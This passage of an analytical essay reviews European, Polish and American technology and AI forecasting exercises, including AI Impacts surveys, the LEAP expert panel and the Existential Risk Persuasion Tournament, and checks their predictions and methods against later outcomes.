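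The ranking is also hard to disprove. Educational technology became indispensable for a while during the COVID-19 pandemic, when European schools moved lessons online, but nobody can work out how many jobs it has created compared with technology for health or government. Even if someone could, a defender of the ranking might reply that governments had invested too little in education. The EU's target of spending 3% of GDP on research by 2010 was much easier to check, and actual spending was about 2%.

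A funder may reasonably prefer a ranking to a list of dates, because a ranking shows where support is broad and the funder can act on it immediately. But the funder never learns whether the experts' judgement was good, so it cannot choose better experts next time. The funder could reduce this problem by also asking the experts what measurable change each favoured application would bring by a given year if it received funding.

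FISTERA's scenarios also leaned towards what participants wanted. Experts at a workshop considered four scenarios for how Europe might look in 2015. They thought the one with incompatible standards, political crises and worries about private data came closest to what Europe might expect. They then combined parts of all four into a more hopeful "success scenario", which FISTERA used to draw up policy priorities.

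### Technology trajectories

FISTERA made statements about specific years in a separate part of the project. Its researchers built a database of about 200 technologies and linked them to the functions they provide, the services that use those functions, and the places where people use the services. Each of the more than 2,500 links had a strength rating for 2004, 2010 and 2020, and these ratings drew on the opinions of many experts.

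An algorithm then searched for "attractors", technologies whose links multiplied and clustered over time. In theory, progress in these would speed up progress elsewhere. It found seven: batteries, bandwidth, storage, radio propagation, embedded systems (computers built into other objects), information semantics (matching information to a user's situation) and tiny operating systems for devices such as sensors. Because the links came from human judgement, the algorithm could only reveal patterns in what the contributors already believed. Compañó and colleagues acknowledged that the database's design would always influence the results.

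Some of the hardware forecasts were good. Compañó and colleagues expected chips with over a billion transistors by 2010, and Intel was selling one in 2006. They thought home connections of about 100 megabits a second would satisfy 99% of needs well beyond 2020, which still seems reasonable, since streaming a film in 4K takes about a quarter of that. But they expected fuel cells to be standard in laptops by 2020, and almost every laptop still ran on a lithium-ion battery that year.

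They expected most European homes to have hundreds of terabits (tens of terabytes) of storage by 2020. Few homes had nearly that much, because people increasingly kept their photographs and documents in companies' data centres and streamed their films. Amazon started renting out storage over the internet in 2006, the year of FISTERA's final report.

FISTERA generally expected computing to spread into local storage, sensors and handsets that would form networks without central infrastructure. Handsets did become powerful, but they rely on mobile operators and large data centres. Compañó and colleagues, like Sharpe, also expected each device to do a single job, but the iPhone, which Apple announced in January 2007, combined several. They also wrongly expected privacy objections to identification technology to fade after 2010 as culture changed. In 2018 the EU began to apply a strict data protection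 law that limits the use of biometric data.

The entry for artificial intelligence forecast an "operational intelligence" comparable to a lizard's by 2010 and a mouse's by 2020. Moravec had earlier proposed the same animals and dates for robots. FISTERA offered no test for these levels, and it is hard to think of a fair one. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, but no robot could match a mouse at finding food and shelter in an unfamiliar building. The comparison makes sense only if machines acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did.

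FISTERA's final report mentions machine learning and neural networks mainly in an analysis of scientific publications, as areas where computing overlapped with cognitive science and biotechnology. The convergence of these fields with nanotechnology was one of FISTERA's four main technology priorities, so machine learning did get some attention. But it was not an attractor, and a funder could hardly have guessed from the report that it would dominate AI by 2020.

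Rader (2006), in *FISTERA project publishes final report*, listed seven possible disruptions, most of them with dates, but said they "should not be treated as predictions". One was that the disappearance of the PC would become pronounced from 2008–2010 onwards. This claim is hard to score because "disappearance" is vague. Manufacturers still shipped more than 250 million PCs in 2020, but by then many people did most of their computing on phones.

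### What the national exercises missed

FISTERA also compared the exercises that eight European countries had run for themselves: Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Hungary, Austria and the Czech Republic. In *First Report on Review and Analysis of National Foresight*, Rader, Böhle and colleagues (2003) warned that panels could easily repeat fashionable opinions, such as the special importance of electronic commerce during the internet boom. Most of the exercises failed to explore unexpected breakthroughs or disasters properly. They also seldom addressed cutting-edge research, because most concentrated on applications. Yet participants found it hard to imagine applications for a technology when they knew little about it except that it would be important.

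Rader and colleagues noted that forecasters had failed to predict the success of the internet and of GSM mobile phones. Sweden had studied older technologies to see why most had not fulfilled their early promise. Rader and colleagues recommended doing the same for unexpected successes. This makes sense because forecasters who study failures alone can only learn to be less optimistic.

In their later comparison, which included Asian and North American studies, Compañó and colleagues found broad agreement about the main technologies. The studies seemed to agree, for example, that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. But many of them used the same background material, including the semiconductor industry's own roadmap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Only three discussed information retrieval, although Google was already a household name. FISTERA did better on this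 subject. It expected the value of content to shift to whoever could find and package it, and named Google and Apple as well placed.

### Numbers from a Polish survey

SCETIST, a Polish project on information technologies until 2025, asked experts for numerical estimates. Skulimowski (2021), in *Visions of a Future Research Workplace Arising from Recent Foresight Exercises*, describes two Delphi rounds in 2012 and 2013 and a later update. More than 100 people took part, but they chose which questions to answer. Between 45 and 48 answered each question below, estimating a percentage for each of four years. For most questions, the organisers weighted the answers by the respondents' confidence and by a competence score based partly on their publications, but weighting usually made little difference.

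Several questions concerned "global expert systems", which would connect people, databases, sensors and software. A system that could not answer a question would pass the missing part on to others and combine their replies. The mean answers were:

| Percentage | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who consider online information fully representative of their field | 26 | 29 | 40 | 47 |
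| Online quantitative information that someone has processed and verified | 17 | 23 | 28 | 38 |
| Web information that an expert system can use to answer any question | 2 | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Questions from internet users that they try to answer online | 39 | 49 | 61 | 72 |
| Problems that expert systems solve better than human experts | 14 | 23 | 32 | 46 |

The forecasts for 2020 and 2025 are now due, but their precision is misleading. Nobody counts the questions that people ask a colleague instead of a search engine. The survey also did not define a set of problems for comparing machines with experts. In 2025, machines would have matched experts on a much higher share of examination questions than of practical tasks such as fixing leaking pipes.

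In the forecast about software that could answer any question, at least two-fifths of the weighted answers for 2020 were zero, meaning that the respondent did not believe such software would exist by then. That was reasonable, but by 2025 several AI assistants could search the web, interpret text and images, and attempt almost any question. The median forecast for 2025 was 10%. Skulimowski estimates that Google had indexed about 10% of the data on the open web since 2012, so an assistant relying on a similar index might use about the share the panel expected. This comparison does not measure how often the assistant's answers are right.

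Skulimowski himself checked the respondents' forecast that the web would hold 1.6 zettabytes of information in 2020 (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). He found a figure of 2 zettabytes for 2019, which he considered close. But the statistic he cites appears to measure consumer internet traffic. A film adds to traffic every time someone streams it, without adding to the information stored, so the comparison cannot confirm the forecast.

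Skulimowski also fitted a logistic curve to the answers about the share of problems that machines solve better. The curve gives the percentage in year *t* as 100/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *k* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the year in which the share reaches 50%. He put that year at 2037 and called it a kind of singularity in a limited sense. Fitting this curve to the four means in the table gives a *k* of about 0.105 and a *t*₀ of about 2032, so the later date must reflect another modelling choice, such as a ceiling below 100%. Either curve is fitted to guesses, which are a weaker basis for extrapolation than the measurements used to project chip performance.

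MOVING, a later EU project, included a follow-up Delphi on learning and research platforms. Its experts estimated that people would try to answer over 90% of questions online, a much higher share than in the earlier survey. Expert opinion had apparently changed greatly within a few years, even about a familiar trend.

For brain-computer interfaces, Skulimowski gives expectations without figures. He reports that implants transmit data best, but that the greatest hopes rest on wearable devices. These would connect researchers directly to expert systems and to each other's brains. He describes three scenarios:

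- **Optimistic:** people use such interfaces to control increasingly powerful AI.
- **Pessimistic:** AI sets the goals of research and people merely assist.
- **Neutral:** setbacks slow technology down and postpone the competition between people and machines beyond 2030.

The optimistic scenario differed from the pessimistic one mainly in assuming that brain-computer interfaces would become good enough. By 2026, AI had advanced much faster than the interfaces, and researchers directed it by typing and speaking. None of the three scenarios describes this combination. Skulimowski was more accurate in expecting software to produce professional scientific papers with little human help. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that reviewers for a conference workshop had accepted a paper written by its software.

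### Twelve futurists on 2040

*Interlinked Computing in 2040* (Weir, Dyson and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller Delphi run from Lancaster University. The researchers started with futurists the lead author knew and found others through them. They interviewed nine people for about an hour each and drew 36 forecasts from the interviews. Three more experts joined when the researchers asked for comments on the forecasts. The researchers then selected five forecasts to discuss in detail.

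All 12 experts agreed that competition between states and between technology companies would lead developers to cut corners on AI safety by 2040. All ten who had an opinion expected people to trade digital tokens representing ownership of online assets. Eight of ten thought AI would make it harder to tell truth from fiction, and five of seven expected accidents to become harder to tell from attacks. Three of seven thought quantum computing would have little impact by 2040.

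In their conclusion, Weir and colleagues state the forecast about AI safety more strongly, saying that cut corners "will have led to major disasters", and still report that 12 out of 12 experts agreed. The experts had agreed unanimously only that corners would be cut, and they disagreed about disasters. Two considered an accident with a million deaths plausible by 2040, while others did not, though several suggested smaller accidents that might each kill ten thousand.

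Interviews with 12 people show little about what experts in general believe. If the 12 were a random sample and all agreed, we could be 95% confident that at least 78% of the wider group would agree too. For the quantum forecast, which three of seven experts favoured, the 95% confidence interval for the share in favour runs from about 10% to 82%. But the experts were recruited through personal contacts rather than at random, and the interviews coincided with intense media interest in generative AI. Even a perfect sample would measure only how many experts hold a belief, which doesn't establish how likely it is to be true.

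Weir and colleagues justified forecasting partly by the high hit rate of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computing. Those predictions drew on long-run trends and mostly concerned what machines would do, whereas most of the Lancaster forecasts concern how companies, states and the public will behave, which is harder to extrapolate.

A small panel is better at finding ideas. If one in five experts would raise a concern, a random group of 12 has a 93% chance of including at least one who would. For a concern that only one in twenty would raise, the chance is 46%. Interviews with a small panel can therefore help the organisers of a larger survey decide what to ask, but will probably miss many of the more unusual concerns.

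## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

The Lancaster study had too few experts to show what a whole field believes. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has tried to find out by writing to every author it could reach from leading AI conferences. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, though respondents answered it in December 2024.

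The first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, bringing the number of invitations to about 20,000. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth survey and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

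### One round and an average curve

Respondents to these surveys answer once and never see each other's answers, unlike in a Delphi. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi that MIT researchers ran with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. A survey's single round therefore preserves disagreement, but respondents cannot correct their answers if they misread a question, or learn from each other's reasons. AI Impacts tries to catch misreadings beforehand by having test respondents think aloud as they answer.

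It also keeps the wording almost identical from one survey to the next, whereas the RAND organisers changed theirs between rounds. The respondents change, though, and only about 6% of those in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, combines forecasts given in two forms. Half the respondents estimate how many years will pass before a development becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimate its probability at three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gives a smooth curve of that person's probability for every year, and then average the curves.

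If three people's curves stand at 90%, 45% and 15% in 2047, the average is 50%. The group's median date is therefore 2047, even though that is not the median date of any of the three. The method also cannot represent someone who thinks the development may never happen, because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually.

### All tasks or all occupations

The surveys' best-known question asks when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Adoption may come long after feasibility. Other respondents estimate when the full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines could perform every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

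| Survey | Response rate | Respondents | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations, in the last column, should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, in the column before it. It is later in all four surveys, by 69 years in the 2023 survey and by 56 years in the latest.

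Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents gave dates for four (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The first difference could hardly produce a gap of 69 years unless respondents thought a major disruption very likely. The second seems a more likely explanation, since anyone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date. AI Impacts could test this by putting the same preliminary questions before the question about tasks.

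The form of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that made the news. The shift is still informative, because both surveys mixed the two formats, and even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave overall.

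The cause of the shift is less clear. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and respondents may have learned from it how fast the field was moving. But their dates for 32 specific tasks became only one year earlier on average, so they evidently did not derive their date for all tasks from their dates for particular ones.

The fourth survey's answers were also 21 months old when they appeared, and many researchers may have changed their minds since. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said it already existed. The sample is small and the definition much weaker than "every task", so the poll doesn't contradict the 2042 forecast.

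### Grading the 2016 milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones that can be checked. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey's 32 milestones as of 2023. The table shows the milestones that machines had reached by then and those that were overdue, with the dates respondents gave in 2016 and 2022. A date such as 2020.5 is a median that fell between two years.

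| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
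| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
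| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021.5 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and concluded that the 2016 respondents leaned neither way. His own list doesn't quite support this. It shows six forecasts that were too late but eight that were too early, since three milestones arrived later than forecast and five more were overdue.

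Grading the forecasts in 2023 also affects the balance of early and late arrivals, because a milestone due in 2026 could already be early but could not yet be late. All six early arrivals had a forecast date of 2026. Of the nine milestones due by 2022, one arrived on time, three were up to a year late and five had not arrived. So the respondents were too optimistic about the near future, especially about games and handling objects, but too pessimistic about language and programming, where progress also exceeded the expectations of the British Cognitive Systems project.

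The researchers' largest errors became clear after Alexander's grading. They expected machines to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. The researchers did not expect machines to prove new theorems hard enough for top mathematics journals until 2066. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shared a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Problems, which are among the most heavily studied in mathematics. Mathematicians working independently also claimed credit, but they too had used AI models. If the proof holds up, this forecast was forty years too late.

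The eleven milestones reached by 2023 came, on average, about two years earlier than forecast in 2016. Adding the two mathematics milestones raises the average to about seven years. Both averages leave out the overdue milestones, which would lower them.

The 2022 respondents did worse. All eleven milestones arrived before the dates they gave, but this is weak evidence of error, because the earliest of those dates was 2024 and none could have counted as late in 2023. Stronger evidence is that machines had already reached four of the eleven when the survey opened, yet respondents dated these between 2025 and 2027. ChatGPT reached five others about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. By Alexander's count, eight milestones arrived before the date at which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. If the group had been well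 calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

He suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same number, as Japan's panels roughly did for computer-controlled traffic, and would not have moved if they had kept to the same date. Respondents who always say "about six years" will seem to have foreseen a breakthrough if the survey happens to take place six years before it.

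People disagree about how good this record is. In Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says many AI experts do not have a good record of forecasting AI, while Grace and her colleagues think the 2016 survey did a "fairly good job". Alexander himself calls the grading hard and subjective. For example, the poker verdict is based on a program that beat champions in 2019 but never entered the World Series.

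The overdue milestones are even harder to grade. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* do it within a year of deciding to. Laboratories have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the lack of a winning program doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Some of the five milestones may have been feasible on time, which would make the 2016 respondents look less optimistic about the near future.

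### Five levels of transformative AI

A single threshold such as "every task" also hides what people expect to happen on the way there. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, therefore asked about five. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers, a rate of 40%. They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but kept this term and its rivals out of the questionnaire. Instead, they asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. Three questions concerned all AI systems taken together, and two concerned a single broadly capable system. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

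| Share of paid tasks | Done by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | all systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | all systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents thought there was an even chance that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028, forty years before they expected it to do nearly all of them. They expected the wait for 99% of tasks to be twice as long as the wait for 90%. A question about *all* tasks or occupations therefore mostly measures opinion about the hardest few, and a government that planned around the answer might prepare decades too late. The pattern also fits the guess that respondents give later dates when they think about the last job to be automated.

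The five levels also made some of the answers easier to check for consistency. The mean forecast for 90% of tasks was 65 years for all systems together but 61 years for one broad system. These forecasts are inconsistent, because all systems together include the broad system and so can't reach 90% later than it does. A few very large answers can distort a mean in this way, and the medians are in the right order. The researchers also had to leave out respondents who in effect answered "never", 15 people for each of the 99% questions, so the late dates are somewhat earlier than they would be if everyone were counted.

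The forecasts depended heavily on who answered. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences. A survey in 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, but over 40% of its 170 respondents came from groups that worked on general AI.

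### Good and bad outcomes

AI Impacts also asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives median answers of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad (for example, human extinction). These total 80% because each median was calculated separately. The median for extremely good outcomes was down to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in every survey.

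Most respondents take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In a separate question, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth survey. Opinion shifted less than this doubling suggests. Respondents favour round numbers, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump. Across all three versions of the question, the share who answered 10% or more rose only from about 47% to 51%.

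The versions of the question also gave inconsistent results. One asked about extinction or disempowerment through human *inability to control* AI, which is only one way AI advances could cause either outcome. Yet in 2023 this narrower event received a median probability of 10%, against 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, but with samples of 661 and 1,321, the narrower event should have had the lower median if respondents had clear probabilities in mind.

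People often quote the result as if the question had been narrower. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, describes the median view as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, and that extinction may account for only a small part of their answers.

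The format of the answer may matter even more here than it does for dates. In another study, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than other respondents did. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a good reason to think that respondents mean roughly what they write, but they might answer differently after more thought. In 2022, superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of only 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

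Low response rates could also bias the results. When Grace (2024) summarised the third survey online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI had probably ignored the invitation. AI Impacts answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

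The last point shows that researchers strongly worried about AI did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who did not reply, some of whom may have ignored the survey because they were unconcerned. Portfolio adds that the fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

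Respondents worried more about other risks than about severe long-run outcomes. In the fourth survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% or fewer said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. They were split on the pace of AI progress: 34% would feel most optimistic if it sped up over the next five years, and 34% if it slowed down. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with a median of 10%, since a person can think a disaster possible and still worry more about something more likely.

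### Asking people who are not forecasters

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political forces that affect progress. The FAQ gives two reasons for surveying them anyway. The first is that the survey refutes the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. The second, which Gordon and Helmer also gave in 1964, is that policymakers have to guess about the future regardless.

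The first reason holds even if every respondent forecasts badly, because the claim was about what researchers believe. The second justifies collecting informed guesses, but not preferring AI researchers' guesses to other people's. Respondents in 2022 did not recognise several things machines could already do, so publishing at a leading conference does not guarantee an up-to-date view of the whole field.

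AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and using them to prompt more careful analysis, rather than acting on the exact figures. Such analysis had not settled the date by 2023 either. Grace and colleagues cite five explicit models of when AI will reach a general human level or transform society, with median dates ranging from 2052 to after the year 3000.

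## Repeated expert panels and forecasts of AI's economic effects

Most people who answer an AI Impacts survey never answer another, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the median answer comes from new evidence or new respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how to make better forecasts, started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years.

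### How the panel works

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. None had to show skill at forecasting. For comparison, the panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

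For many numerical questions, panellists give their median forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. In 2025, for example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. These ranges show how unsure each expert is, unlike the quartiles of a Delphi survey. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and their own uncertainty for the other 49%.

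Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For instance, the public's median forecast was that AI would assist with 10% of work hours. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers.

Each question needs a rule for deciding the answer later. Some rules use a published series, such as Our World in Data's figures for private investment in AI, but published figures can be revised. When panellists forecast a share of work hours, the institute showed them a current figure of 2%. The researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% expected a ninefold rise, but the forecast will prove correct if the share rises little more than fourfold from the new midpoint.

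When no data series measures a concept, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to settle the question by the panel's own judgement. One question asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the experts' average answers, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, as the chances of each scenario. But an expert who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will, and otherwise none. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its wording after readers objected.

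### The forecasts of 2026

In April and May 2026 the institute asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system had to meet three conditions to count:

- it is commercially available
- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
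- it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily omit the condition attached to these forecasts. Multiplying the experts' 80% estimate by their conditional probabilities gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On this rough calculation, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

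These dates are surprisingly late compared with the forecasts of the AI researchers in the previous section, who gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. A machine that good and that cheap would also meet LEAP's conditions once it went on sale. The time needed to bring a feasible system to market and persuade a majority of the panel may explain part of the gap. But LEAP also asks economists and policy researchers, and the two groups may disagree.

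The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture is level 9 (a "technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%, so they saw about a one-in-three chance that AI would reach level 9 or higher.

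Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Asking the same people twice also revealed changes in both directions. Only 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

### Benchmarks that moved faster than the panel

The same survey asked about the length of software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, the organisation that makes these measurements, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The best result had risen by 84% of the expected increase in under three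 weeks.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace a model would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert did not expect an even chance of reaching eight hours until 2030. The experts may have expected a slowdown after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them.

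Earlier forecasts also look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored over 97% on the benchmark's hardest tier, which that forecast did not cover. Experts also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. If the proof OpenAI shared in September 2026 holds up, AI did this about fourteen years before that date.

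Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

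The known errors in LEAP's forecasts concern AI capabilities. They do not show that its experts are also too cautious about work hours or companionship, since those questions have not yet resolved. Companies can take years to use what a model can already do, and a high test score may overstate how useful the model is in practice.

### The existential risk tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has a longer record to judge. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks made forecasts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute analyses these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and gives the main results in *What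 did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
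| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If they are treated as one surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

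It is also unclear whether the experts did better because they knew more about AI. Climate experts were too optimistic about their own field. They expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. They were also less accurate than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen produced with renewable electricity. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

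Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. These assumptions were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

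The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Neither the superforecasters' general skill at forecasting nor their underestimation of progress on AI benchmarks is a reason to prefer or reject their very low estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

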